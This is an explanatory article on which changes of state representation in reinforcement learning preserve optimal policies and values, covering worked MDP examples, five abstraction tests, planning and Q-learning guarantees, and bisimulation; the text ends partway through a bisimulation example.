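# Which changes of state representation preserve an agent's optimal behaviour and values

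## States, policies, values and changes of representation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program or robot, called an agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. The agent acts on a representation of its situation, such as a board position, a list of sensor readings or the internal activity of a neural network. Engineers may change this representation because the problem has too many states to solve, an omitted detail turns out to matter, or a new camera replaces an old one. The theory of state abstraction is the study of which changes preserve the agent's best behaviour and the reward it can expect.

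The word "values" has two senses here, and a change of representation can preserve one without preserving the other. In the technical sense, the value of a state is the future reward an agent can expect from it. In the everyday sense, an agent's values are its goals, which the reward is supposed to express.

### The Markov decision process

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, the expected reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each time step the agent observes the current state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state.

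The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go and recharge. If searching on a low battery drains it completely, somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. A real battery has a continuum of charge levels, so using two states is already a choice of representation. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) point out in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that nobody has access to the raw states of the world, so every MDP rests on some description of them.

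The Markov property requires the next state and reward to depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Changing how the state describes the world can therefore break the property.

The agent's aim is to maximise the expected discounted return,

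$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step and as 9 if it comes one step later. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, so discounting keeps the sum finite. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ maximises only the next reward.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under that policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A star marks the best achievable versions. These satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

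$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

In words, the value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. For a finite MDP with $\gamma$ below 1, these equations have exactly one solution. Several policies may achieve these values, so "the" optimal policy is often one of several equally good ones.

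An agent that stores $Q^*$ can act by choosing the action with the largest entry for its current state. An agent that stores only $V^*$ also needs a model of where each action leads, and that model must use the same names for states as the $V^*$ table.

A change to a task can also preserve optimal behaviour while altering values. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward in a task that never ends raises every value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, or $10c$ at a discount of 0.9, but doesn't change the best policy. This is acceptable to someone who needs only the actions, but not to someone who compares the agent's predicted return with a fixed threshold.

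### A three-state example

A very small MDP can show most of what can go wrong. The agent starts in $s_0$ and makes two decisions, and then the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9 and all transitions are deterministic.

| State | Action | Reward | Leads to | $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | a | 0 | $s_1$ | 9 |
| $s_0$ | b | 1 | $s_2$ | 2.8 |
| $s_1$ | a | 10 | end | 10 |
| $s_1$ | b | 0 | end | 0 |
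| $s_2$ | a | 2 | end | 2 |
| $s_2$ | b | 0 | end | 0 |

The last column comes from working backwards. Nothing follows the end, so $Q^*$ in $s_1$ and $s_2$ is just the immediate reward, which gives $V^*(s_1) = 10$ and $V^*(s_2) = 2$. In $s_0$, action a is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and action b is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. Hence $V^*(s_0) = 9$, and the best policy is to choose a everywhere. The agent gives up a sure reward of 1 now for a better position afterwards. (Any discount factor above 1/8 leads to the same choice.)

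### Abstractions and the MDPs they induce

Solving the Bellman equation means solving one equation per state, and realistic problems have far too many states for that. Backgammon, for example, has about $10^{20}$ states. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) gives the example of a robot that picks up and places objects, where the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. Researchers hope that most of the distinctions among these states don't matter. This is true in some standard benchmarks, where Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, obtained small abstract models from which they could compute near-optimal policies for the original models.

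A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each state of the original MDP, called a ground state, to an abstract state. The agent treats ground states with the same image as one state. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of a wide, empty hallway with an exit at the far end. A grid $N$ cells wide and $M$ cells long has $N \times M$ positions. Sideways position is irrelevant to getting out, so $\phi$ can keep only the distance along the hall, which leaves $M$ abstract states.

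To plan on the abstract states, one needs rewards and transition probabilities for them, and here there is a choice to make. If two ground states pay different rewards for the same action, what does the merged state pay? The usual answer is a weighted average. Each ground state gets a weight $w(s)$ between 0 and 1, the weights within each abstract state sum to 1, and for abstract states $x$ and $x'$

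$$r_\phi(x,a) = \sum_{s \in x} w(s)\, r(s,a), \qquad p_\phi(x' \mid x,a) = \sum_{s \in x} \sum_{s' \in x'} w(s)\, p(s' \mid s,a).$$

The result is the abstract MDP. The definition doesn't restrict the weights any further, so one $\phi$ generally yields many abstract MDPs. When an agent estimates the abstract model from experience, the weights are in effect the frequencies with which it visited each ground state, so they change with its behaviour.

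Merging $s_1$ and $s_2$ into a single state $m$, with weight $w$ on $s_1$ and $1-w$ on $s_2$, gives action a in $m$ a reward of $10w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 8w$. With equal weights the reward is 6, which no ground state yields.

Any policy for the abstract MDP defines a lifted policy for the original one. In ground state $s$, the lifted policy takes the action that the abstract policy assigns to $\phi(s)$, so it treats all ground states within one abstract state alike. In the three-state example, there are eight deterministic policies before the merge and four after it.

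### How merging destroys the Markov property

The abstract MDP is Markov by construction, but the process the agent experiences, seen through $\phi$, may not be. In the merged example, suppose an agent in $m$ takes action $a$. If its previous action was $a$, it is in $s_1$ and receives 10, and if its previous action was $b$, it is in $s_2$ and receives 2. The reward depends on history that $m$ does not include, so no single value of $r_\phi(m,a)$ is right in both cases, and the weight $w$ only sets a compromise between 10 and 2.

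Transitions can fail in the same way. Vereecken and colleagues construct a five-state MDP in which actions a and b lead from the first state to different intermediate states, which the abstraction merges. Taking action a from the merged state leads deterministically to one successor if the agent arrived by a, and to another if it arrived by b. The correct transition probabilities therefore depend on the previous action as well as on the merged state and the current action.

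This isn't always harmful. Merging just one row of cells in Abel's hallway makes the model wrong about which column the agent will be in after it steps forward, because $\phi$ drops the column and the prediction depends on the weights instead. But the column doesn't affect reaching the exit, so the model still supports a good policy. And if merged states give the same rewards and lead to each abstract state with the same probabilities (a condition called bisimulation), the weights drop out of both formulas, and every choice of weights gives the same, accurate model.

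### Four ways to change a representation

*Merging states* is the change described so far. It shrinks the problem and removes policies from the agent's reach.

*Splitting states* adds distinctions, whereas merging removes them. The old policy can still be used, because each new state inherits the action of the state it came from. Vereecken and colleagues prove that one abstraction is finer than another exactly when its lifted policies include all of the other's, so a split can't lower the best achievable value. But a policy that was optimal with the merged state $m$ may be much worse than the best policy available once $m$ is split back into $s_1$ and $s_2$. Splitting also makes learning harder, since the agent has more states to gather experience about.

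*Recoding states one to one* changes only their names. Vereecken and colleagues describe a gridworld of five cells bent around an obstacle. One can number the cells from 1 to 5 or label them with coordinates. Both labellings identify every cell, so a policy written in one translates exactly into the other.

A recoding that loses no information can still change behaviour if only part of the agent is translated. Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ exchange names in the agent's model of where actions lead, but its stored table of $V^*$ keeps the old names. Looking one step ahead from $s_0$, the agent now computes $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ for a and $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ for b, and wrongly picks b. Recoding also matters for learners that treat nearby codes as similar, as neural networks tend to. In that gridworld the start and the goal are four steps apart and their state numbers differ by four, but their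 coordinates are only two apart. A recoding that is harmless for a lookup table can therefore change what such a learner generalises from one state to another.

*Replacing the representation with no known map* is the hardest case, and the usual one for neural networks. Such a network has an encoder, which turns observations into an internal representation, and a controller, which turns that representation into actions. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of changing weather, where the agent would ideally switch to an encoder suited to the new conditions and keep its controller without retraining. But separately trained encoders don't share a representation, so the map between them has to be estimated from data, and the estimate will be slightly off. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*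 (2025) reports experiments of this kind, including some in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, where even a slight mismatch may send the craft off course and crash it.

An agent's state representation can also change without anyone deciding to change it. While an agent trains online, each update to the encoder shifts the agent's internal coordinates, and the controller has to keep adapting to them. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) calls this problem coordinate drift.

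### Three questions about any change

When someone asks whether a change of representation "preserves optimal behaviour", they may be asking any of three things, and the answers differ.

A new representation cannot express the old optimal policy if it merges two states in which that policy acts differently, and no amount of learning will help. If several policies are optimal, the representation only needs to express one of them. Abel measures the loss by subtracting the best lifted policy's value in the original MDP from the optimal value. The full MDP has a policy that is at least as good as all others from every state, but Vereecken and colleagues note that there may be no such policy among the lifted ones, since one may do better from some states and another from others. Abel avoids this problem by averaging value over the states in which the agent starts.

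This loss is zero when $s_1$ and $s_2$ are merged, because the old best policy was to choose $a$ everywhere, and an agent can do that without telling $s_1$ from $s_2$.

*Will re-planning on the new representation find that policy?* Re-planning means computing or learning a policy afresh instead of carrying over the old one. Abel states that being able to represent a good policy is necessary for learning it but not sufficient, and the gap can be large, as the same merge shows. In the abstract MDP, $m$ is worth $2 + 8w$ however the agent gets there. From $s_0$, action a is therefore worth $0.9(2 + 8w)$ and action b is worth $1 + 0.9(2 + 8w)$. Action b is worth exactly 1 more for every choice of weights, so the planner chooses it. The lifted policy then goes to $s_2$, and the agent collects $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$ instead of the 9 it collected before.

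The predicted values are also wrong. At equal weights, the abstract MDP gives $s_0$ a value of 6.4. If the agent gathered nearly all its data under the old policy, which was good, then it almost always visited $s_1$, so $w$ is close to 1. The model then assigns the bad action b a value of nearly 10, which is even higher than at equal weights.

Re-planning fails here because the planner's model treats $m$ as if it were a Markov state. Running the four remaining policies in the original environment and comparing their total returns would identify the right one, which returns 9. So whether re-planning succeeds depends on the planning method as well as on $\phi$. Abel and colleagues study the method that fails here. They take the optimal policy of the abstract MDP, lift it to the ground MDP, and ask how much value it loses there. In this example it loses 6.2, although the best expressible policy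 loses nothing.

*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a stricter requirement, "optimal policy equivalence", under which every optimal ground policy must map to an optimal abstract policy and every optimal abstract policy must come from an optimal ground one. This rules out cases such as the merge of $s_1$ and $s_2$, where choosing action $a$ in every state is optimal before the merge but not after.

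A change of representation can also affect values in the sense of goals, because the reward may no longer mean the same thing. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the reward as the designer's way of communicating what the agent should achieve, and warns that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game. A designer who avoids that mistake still defines the reward in terms of particular states. Suppose the 10 in $s_1$ stands for a completed delivery and the 2 in $s_2$ for a partial one. After the merge, the agent's model has a reward of $2 + 8w$ for reaching the merged state, and the abstract reward no longer contains the distinction the designer cared about. After a wholesale replacement, there may be no state that corresponds to "completed delivery". Translating the reward into a new set of states then requires deciding what the designer meant,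 which the Bellman equation cannot determine.

An agent can succeed on the first two questions but fail on this one. If its policy is frozen and correctly translated, it will keep making deliveries after the switch whatever has happened to the reward, so an error in the reward shows up only when training resumes.

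## Five tests for which states may be merged

In the three-state example, the best policy could still be expressed after $s_1$ and $s_2$ were merged, but re-planning did not find it. Predicting such failures before merging requires a condition that can be checked on the states themselves. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorted the many conditions researchers had already proposed into five types, from strict to permissive.

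Each type is defined by a test for pairs of states. In Abel's formal version, an abstraction $\phi$ belongs to a type if every pair of ground states that $\phi$ merges passes that type's test. The abstraction doesn't have to merge every pair that passes, so the trivial abstraction, which merges nothing, belongs to all five types.

### The five conditions

In what follows, $s$ and $t$ are two ground states that $\phi$ maps to the same abstract state.

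*The model test* requires the same reward for every action, and the same probability of moving into each abstract state $x$:

$$r(s,a) = r(t,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in x} p(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' \in x} p(s' \mid t,a) \qquad \text{for all } a, x.$$

This is bisimulation. The two states may lead to different ground states, as long as $\phi$ merges those too. Checking a pair of states therefore requires knowing the whole of $\phi$.

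*The all-policies test* ignores how rewards and transitions combine and looks only at the resulting values. Whatever policy the agent follows afterwards, each action must be worth the same in both states:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(t,a) \qquad \text{for all } a, \pi.$$

(Some later papers, including *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024), use the name "$Q^\pi$-irrelevance" for a weaker condition that concerns one fixed policy. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict how a particular policy will perform before deploying it.)

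*The $Q^*$ test* asks for equal values only under optimal behaviour:

$$Q^*(s,a) = Q^*(t,a) \qquad \text{for all } a.$$

*The action-and-value test* looks only at the best action. Some action $a^*$ must be optimal in both states, and it must be worth the same in both:

$$Q^*(s,a^*) = V^*(s) = V^*(t) = Q^*(t,a^*).$$

The other actions may have different values in the two states, provided that none of them beats $a^*$.

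*The action-only test* drops the requirement of equal value. It asks for a single action that is optimal in every ground state of the merged group $x$:

$$\exists a \;\; \forall s \in x \;\; \forall a' : \; Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a').$$

This condition comes from *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005), which calls it policy irrelevance. The paper's main example is a simulated taxi that must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Until the passenger is aboard, the destination doesn't affect where the taxi should go, but it generally does affect the value, because each move gives a reward of −1 and some trips are longer than others. Two states that differ only in a waiting passenger's destination therefore pass the action-only test but generally fail the action-and-value test.

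The formula covers the whole group rather than pairs of states because several actions can tie for optimal. Suppose only action a is optimal in one state, both a and b in a second, and only b in a third. The second state shares an optimal action with each of the other two, but no action is optimal in all three. Jong and Stone describe a similar problem with features. If a state description contains two copies of a feature that the agent needs, the agent can do without either copy but not both.

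### Why each test implies the next

Suppose $s$ and $t$ pass the model test. They give the same immediate reward and lead to each abstract state with the same probability, so their values can differ only if merged states reached later have different values. The same argument applies to those states, so by induction on the number of steps remaining, the values are equal at every horizon, and hence in the limit.

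This argument assumes that the policy acts alike in merged states, and the implication can fail for policies that don't. For example, suppose action $a$ leads from $s$ to $u$ and from $t$ to $v$, while action $b$ ends the episode from either $s$ or $t$, all without reward. In both $u$ and $v$, $a$ gives a reward of 1, $b$ gives 0, and the episode then ends. Merging $s$ with $t$ and $u$ with $v$ passes the model test, but a policy that chooses $a$ in $u$ and $b$ in $v$ has $Q^\pi(s,a) = 0.9$ and $Q^\pi(t,a) = 0$. An agent can't carry out such a policy after the merge, so the exception matters little in practice.

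If "all policies" includes the optimal one, any merge that passes the all-policies test also passes the $Q^*$ test, since $Q^*$ is $Q^\pi$ for an optimal $\pi$. This also holds if the test covers only lifted policies. Policy iteration repeatedly improves a policy by switching, in every state, to the action with the highest $Q^\pi$, until the policy is optimal. If it starts from a lifted policy, merged states have the same $Q^\pi$, so the improved policy can choose the same action in all of them and stay lifted. The optimal policy it reaches is then also lifted, so the test covers it.

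The last two implications are easy to prove. If two states have the same $Q^*$ for every action, then the same action is optimal in both and has the same value. And two states that share an optimal action and its value share an optimal action.

None of these implications runs backwards. With a discount of 0.9, the following pairs each pass one test and fail the next stricter one:

- In $s$ every action pays 9 and ends the episode. In $t$ every action pays 0 and leads to a state where every action pays 10. All actions are worth 9 in both states under every policy, but the one-step models differ.
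- Now change that follow-up state so that only one action pays 10 and the others pay nothing. $Q^*$ is still 9 for every action in both $s$ and $t$, but under a policy that chooses badly in the follow-up state, $t$ is worth 0.
- Action a is worth 10 in both states, while b is worth 0 in $s$ and 8 in $t$. The best action and its value agree but $Q^*$ doesn't.
- In the running example, action a is best in both $s_1$ and $s_2$, but it is worth 10 in one and 2 in the other.

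Moving down the list therefore permits more merging, and each type contains all the abstractions of the types above it.

### Planning after the merge

Walsh, Li and Littman restate the main theorem about planning in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, which is that an optimal policy of the abstract MDP is also optimal in the ground MDP if $\phi$ passes any of the first four tests. There are counterexamples for the action-only test.

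A short calculation shows where the line falls. Take the Bellman equation for each ground state $s$ in an abstract state $x$, and average these equations with the weights $w(s)$ that define the abstract MDP:

$$\sum_{s \in x} w(s)\, Q^*(s,a) = r_\phi(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} \sum_{s \in x} \sum_{s' \in x'} w(s)\, p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

If all ground states in $x'$ have the same optimal value, call it $V^*(x')$, then this factor comes out of the inner sums, and what remains there is the abstract transition probability:

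$$\sum_{s \in x} w(s)\, Q^*(s,a) = r_\phi(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} p_\phi(x' \mid x,a)\, V^*(x').$$

The right-hand side is now what a planner computes in the abstract MDP. Under the $Q^*$ test, the left-hand side is an average of equal numbers, so it equals $Q^*$. The ground values therefore solve the abstract Bellman equation for any choice of weights. That equation has only one solution, so the planner finds the ground values.

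Under the action-and-value test, the left-hand side equals $V^*(x)$ for the shared best action. For any other action it is an average of numbers that are at most $V^*(x)$. So the best action still comes out on top, with the correct value, while the computed values of the other actions depend on the weights. (There is a small catch if some ground state gets zero weight. An action that ties for best everywhere else may then also tie in the abstract MDP, and a planner that picks it will act wrongly in the state with no weight.)

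Under the action-only test, the states in $x'$ may have different values, so $V^*(s')$ cannot be factored out of the sum. The planner uses one averaged value for $x'$, but the true value depends on which ground state the agent reaches.

This is what goes wrong in the running example, where merging $s_1$ and $s_2$ into $m$ passes the action-only test but fails the other four. Both actions in $s_0$ lead to $m$, so its averaged value contributes equally to both, and they differ only in their immediate rewards of 0 and 1. The planner therefore chooses b however $s_1$ and $s_2$ are weighted and earns 2.8, while the old policy, carried over unchanged, still earns 9.

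This loss can be arbitrarily large. If action a in $s_1$ gave a reward of $R$ instead of 10, the old policy would get $0.9R$, but re-planning would still yield 2.8, however large $R$ was.

Jong and Stone give a four-state version of the same failure, with two binary features $X$ and $Y$. One optimal policy ignores $Y$, but an agent that merges the two states with $X = 1$ learns to prefer the action with the larger immediate reward when $X = 0$. They credit Andrew McCallum with the general observation that the distinctions an agent needs to represent an optimal policy may not be enough to learn one.

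Abel's dissertation gives a value loss of zero for the action-only test, but also warns that the test doesn't always preserve the optimal policy. These statements are compatible because the zero loss refers to the best policy the agent can express after the merge, while the warning refers to the policy it finds by solving the abstract MDP.

The first four tests are sufficient but not necessary conditions, so a merge that fails them may still be harmless, either by luck or because of some other structure in the problem. For example, if action b in $s_0$ had a reward of −1 instead of 1, the same merge would still fail all four tests, but the planner would compare 0 with −1 and correctly choose a.

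### Learning after the merge

An agent without a model can learn values directly from experience. The standard method, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates and, after each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, moves one entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new target. With an abstraction, the table has one row per abstract state:

$$Q(\phi(s),a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q(\phi(s),a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\phi(s'),a') \right].$$

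Walsh and colleagues state the corresponding theorem. Under the model, all-policies and $Q^*$ tests, Q-learning converges and yields an optimal ground policy, provided that, as usual, the agent keeps trying every action and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. Under the action-and-value test, the estimates may not converge, but the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, is still optimal. Under the action-only test, Q-learning can converge to estimates whose greedy policy is suboptimal.

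Under the action-and-value test, the entries that may fail to settle are those for suboptimal actions. In the pair of states where a is worth 10 in both and b is worth 0 in one and 8 in the other, the merged entry for b tracks an average of 0 and 8, weighted by how often the agent tries b in each state. This average shifts as the agent's behaviour changes during learning, so the entry may drift indefinitely. If the behaviour stays fixed, the average does too, and Q-learning converges. In both cases the target for b is at most 8, so a remains the greedy choice.

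In the running example, the drift also affects the best action. Suppose the agent starts with the old policy and so nearly always reaches $s_1$. The entry for a in $m$ is then close to 10, which makes a worth about 9 in $s_0$ and b about 10. The agent therefore switches to b and starts reaching $s_2$ instead, so the entry for $m$ falls towards 2. Its estimates for $s_0$ fall to about 1.8 for a and 2.8 for b. The agent now receives the 2.8 it expects, so its ordinary experience contains no sign of a mistake. An occasional exploratory visit to $s_1$ raises the entry for $m$, but this raises the estimates for both actions in $s_0$ equally, so b keeps its lead of 1.

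Walsh and colleagues remark that policy search, which compares whole policies by the total reward they earn, may still work in such cases.

Jong and Stone offer another repair, which keeps the full set of states for the agent's top-level decisions and ignores features only inside options. An option is a packaged behaviour with its own policy, starting states and stopping rule, which the agent can select like a single action. If an option ignores a feature in states where that feature matters, it gets a low value there at the top level, and the agent learns to avoid it in those states. Each option also stops with probability 0.01 at every step, so that the agent can escape a bad abstraction. In tests on 10 × 10 taxi grids with random obstacles, a Q-learner with these options reached an optimal policy much faster than one without, although it had more values to estimate. This is good evidence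 that the action-only test finds useful structure, but the speed-up depends on keeping the full set of states available.

*Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) applies the guarantee for the $Q^*$ test to robotics. It treats a representation for a robot that handles objects as a $Q^*$ abstraction, and uses the convergence theorem to argue that a policy learned on it is optimal for the full problem. However, the experiments used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning that the theorem as stated does not cover.

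### Preserving the differences between actions

It's natural to ask whether the action-only test fails because it discards too much about the actions. It keeps the identity of the best action but not the cost of choosing another. Cao and Zhou (2024), in *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions*, study an intermediate condition that keeps this cost. Two states pass if the difference in value between any two actions is the same in both:

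$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a_0) = Q^*(t,a) - Q^*(t,a_0).$$

Their full definition applies at each time step of a finite problem and allows for other policies afterwards. They cite work on hospital discharge as an example. To decide which patients should stay, a hospital needs to know how much an extra day would change each patient's risk of readmission, but not the absolute risk, which may depend on many more features.

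States with equal $Q^*$ also have equal differences, and states with equal differences share a best action, so the condition is weaker than the $Q^*$ test and stronger than the action-only test. It neither implies nor follows from the action-and-value test.

This test doesn't make re-planning safe, as Cao and Zhou point out. Suppose the reward for b in $s_1$ is 8 instead of 0, and the rest of the running example is unchanged. Action a now beats b by exactly 2 in both $s_1$ and $s_2$, so the merge passes. But $s_1$ is still worth 10 and $s_2$ is still worth 2, both actions in $s_0$ still lead to $m$, and the planner still chooses b. Re-planning needs the merged states to have the same value, because earlier decisions depend on it. Cao and Zhou avoid this problem by estimating $Q$ on the full state and using the smaller representation only for the differences.

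### Carrying an abstraction to new problems

The looser tests refer to $Q^*$, and an agent that already knows $Q^*$ has no need to plan. Walsh and colleagues suggest a way to make the effort worthwhile, which is to find an abstraction on a few solved problems and use it on many new ones. Their General Abstraction Transfer Algorithm (GATA) works in five steps:

1. Solve a sample of source problems with any planning or learning method.
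2. Merge states in each solved problem according to one of the five tests.
3. In each problem, find which features of the state the resulting abstraction depends on. A feature is irrelevant if changing it alone never moves a state to a different abstract state.
4. Combine the results cautiously, by keeping any feature that was relevant in at least one source problem.
5. Drop all other features from the target problem, and plan or learn there.

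GATA doesn't transfer the values themselves, because they depend heavily on the size of the problem. If the sample of source problems is large enough, the theorems on planning and Q-learning also hold for the target. With a small sample or an unusual target, the algorithm may drop a feature that the target needs.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world whose states have four features: the coordinates X and Y, a Color and a Counter. Color and Counter each take $d$ values, and $d$ varies from problem to problem. One action, available everywhere, raises Color by one and costs 1 plus the current Color. Another raises Counter by one and always costs 1. They ran GATA with three of the tests:

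- With the $Q^*$ test it kept Color, X and Y. Counter affects nothing, but Color determines the price of the action that raises it, and $Q^*$ includes the values of bad actions.
- With the action-and-value test it kept X and Y, because the price of a bad action no longer counts.
- With the action-only test it kept X alone. Y affects how much reward the agent can still collect but not what it should do.

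At $d = 100$, each grid position has 10,000 versions without abstraction, 100 under the $Q^*$ test, and one under the action-and-value test. Keeping X alone shrinks the problem further, but standard planning on it gives a suboptimal policy in the target problems. Walsh and colleagues measure success by the time needed to find an optimal policy without transfer, divided by the time needed with it. This ratio is at least 1 for the $Q^*$ and action-and-value tests, and 0 for the action-only test, because the planner never finds an optimal policy. They conclude that the action-and-value test gives the smallest models that still guarantee optimal planning.

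The model test would probably have worked as well as the $Q^*$ test here. As described, the grid world's rewards and movements don't depend on Counter, so one can tell from the one-step model that Counter can be removed, without solving a source problem.

### What each test costs to apply

The table shows the trade-off and, where Walsh and colleagues report them, lists the features kept in the grid world as a measure of compression.

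| Test | What survives the merge | What one must know to apply it | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ($\phi_{model}$) | Rewards, transitions between abstract states, $Q^*$, an optimal policy | Rewards and transition probabilities | Least |
| All policies ($\phi_{Q^\pi}$) | Values of every lifted policy, $Q^*$, an optimal policy | Values under every policy | At least as much as the model test |
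| $Q^*$ ($\phi_{Q^*}$) | $Q^*$, an optimal policy | $Q^*$ for all actions | Keeps Color, X, Y; size grows with $d$ |
| Action and value ($\phi_{a^*}$) | $V^*$, an optimal policy | $V^*$ and the optimal actions | Keeps X, Y; size independent of $d$ |
| Action only ($\phi_{\pi^*}$) | An optimal policy if carried over, but not necessarily if re-planned | The optimal actions | Keeps X; smallest |

Only the model test works directly from a description of the environment. The all-policies test is the least practical as stated, since a problem with 20 states and two actions already has more than a million deterministic policies. The three looser tests require the solution, or at least the optimal actions, before any states can be merged. This often defeats the purpose, because people usually merge states to make a problem solvable.

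The objection has less force when the agent is already trained, because it may well have a table or network estimating $Q^*$ that the tests can use. But estimates contain errors, and the tests require exact relations between values. Jong and Stone ran Q-learning on their four-state example for 50 episodes, long enough to find an optimal policy, but the learned values still wrongly suggested that $Y$ mattered because they broke a tie between two equally good policies. To deal with this, they repeated the learning and applied a statistical test to the results, rejecting irrelevance when the p-value fell below 0.05. For the original taxi problem, which has only 500 states, this took 25 runs of about 75,000 steps each, or nearly two million steps.

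Even perfect estimates may not help much because, as Abel and colleagues point out, exact abstractions find nothing to merge in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. Tolerating a small difference forfeits the guarantee of optimality. *Concurrent Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025), which merges state-action pairs rather than states alone, cites a 2006 result by Van Roy on this point. If the merged values agree exactly, a learner can reach the optimal policy given enough episodes. If they may differ by any positive amount $\epsilon$, there is an MDP in which no learning algorithm that uses the merged representation can find the optimal policy, and the best possible guarantee is a loss bounded by a function of $\epsilon$.

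## Merging states that behave alike at every step (bisimulation)

The model test is the only one of the five that works before the problem is solved. It seems circular, because two states pass if they lead to each abstract state with the same probability, and the abstract states are what the test is meant to find. An algorithm from the 1990s avoids the circularity by starting with too few abstract states and splitting them.

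### The definition and its origins

A bisimulation is an equivalence relation between states such that, for each action, any two equivalent states give the same reward and have the same probability of moving into each class of equivalent states. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) uses this definition of bisimulation, which goes back to Givan, Dean and Greig (2003).

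Bisimulation comes from the theory of concurrent processes. Around 1980, Park and Milner proposed that one process can replace another if each can match every move of the other and the states they reach match in the same way. Larsen and Skou extended the idea to probabilistic processes in 1991, and Dean and Givan (1997) applied it to planning in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*.

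For Markov chains, which have no actions, Kemeny and Snell had already defined a similar condition called lumpability. A partition of the chain's states into blocks is lumpable if all states in a block have the same total probability of moving to each block. The lumped process is then also a Markov chain. Merging $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the running example gave no such guarantee, because what happened next depended on how the agent had arrived.

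Bisimulation requires a match at every step because two states can give the same expected rewards for every fixed sequence of actions and still have different optimal values. Suppose action a leads from $s$ to $u$ or $v$ with equal probability. In $u$, a gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0, and in $v$ the rewards are reversed. From $t$, action a leads to $w$, where either action gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. There are no other rewards, and the episode ends after the second action. An agent that fixes both actions in advance, starting with a, expects 0.5 on the second step from either $s$ or $t$. But an agent that sees which state it has reached before choosing its second action can always get 1 from $s$, while it still averages only 0.5 from $t$.

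Bisimulation does not merge $s$ and $t$, because $w$ is bisimilar to neither $u$ nor $v$. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) compare bisimulation with trace equivalence, which treats two states as equivalent if each action sequence gives the same probabilities of observation sequences from both. They show that the relationship between the two depends on how much of the state the agent can observe.

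### Finding the coarsest bisimulation

An MDP can have many bisimulations. The relation that merges nothing is always one, but it doesn't shrink the problem. The coarsest bisimulation shrinks it the most, and there is always exactly one. If one bisimulation merges $s$ with $t$ and another merges $t$ with $u$, chaining them together gives a bisimulation that merges all three. Chaining together every bisimulation gives the coarsest.

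Dean and Givan's algorithm finds it by splitting blocks of states:

1. Put two states in the same block if they give the same reward for every action.
2. Pick a block $B$ and an action $a$, and compute each state's total probability of entering $B$ after $a$.
3. If the states in some block disagree on this number, split that block into groups that agree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no choice of block and action splits anything.
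5. Build a reduced MDP with one state per block, and copy its rewards and transition probabilities from any member of the block.

For example, a robot delivering a parcel can continue or quit. Quitting gives no reward and ends the job, and continuing does the same once the job is finished.

| State | Reward for continuing | Continuing leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 | West or east corridor, probability 0.5 each |
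| West corridor | 0 | Front door |
| East corridor | 0 | Front or back door, probability 0.5 each |
| Front door | 10 | Finished |
| Back door | 10 | Finished |
| Finished | 0 | Finished |

Step 1 gives two blocks. The doors form one, because continuing pays 10 there, and the other four states form the second.

With the doors as $B$ and "continue" as the action, both corridors lead to a door with probability 1, while the depot and the finished state do so with probability 0. The large block therefore splits into {west, east} and {depot, finished}.

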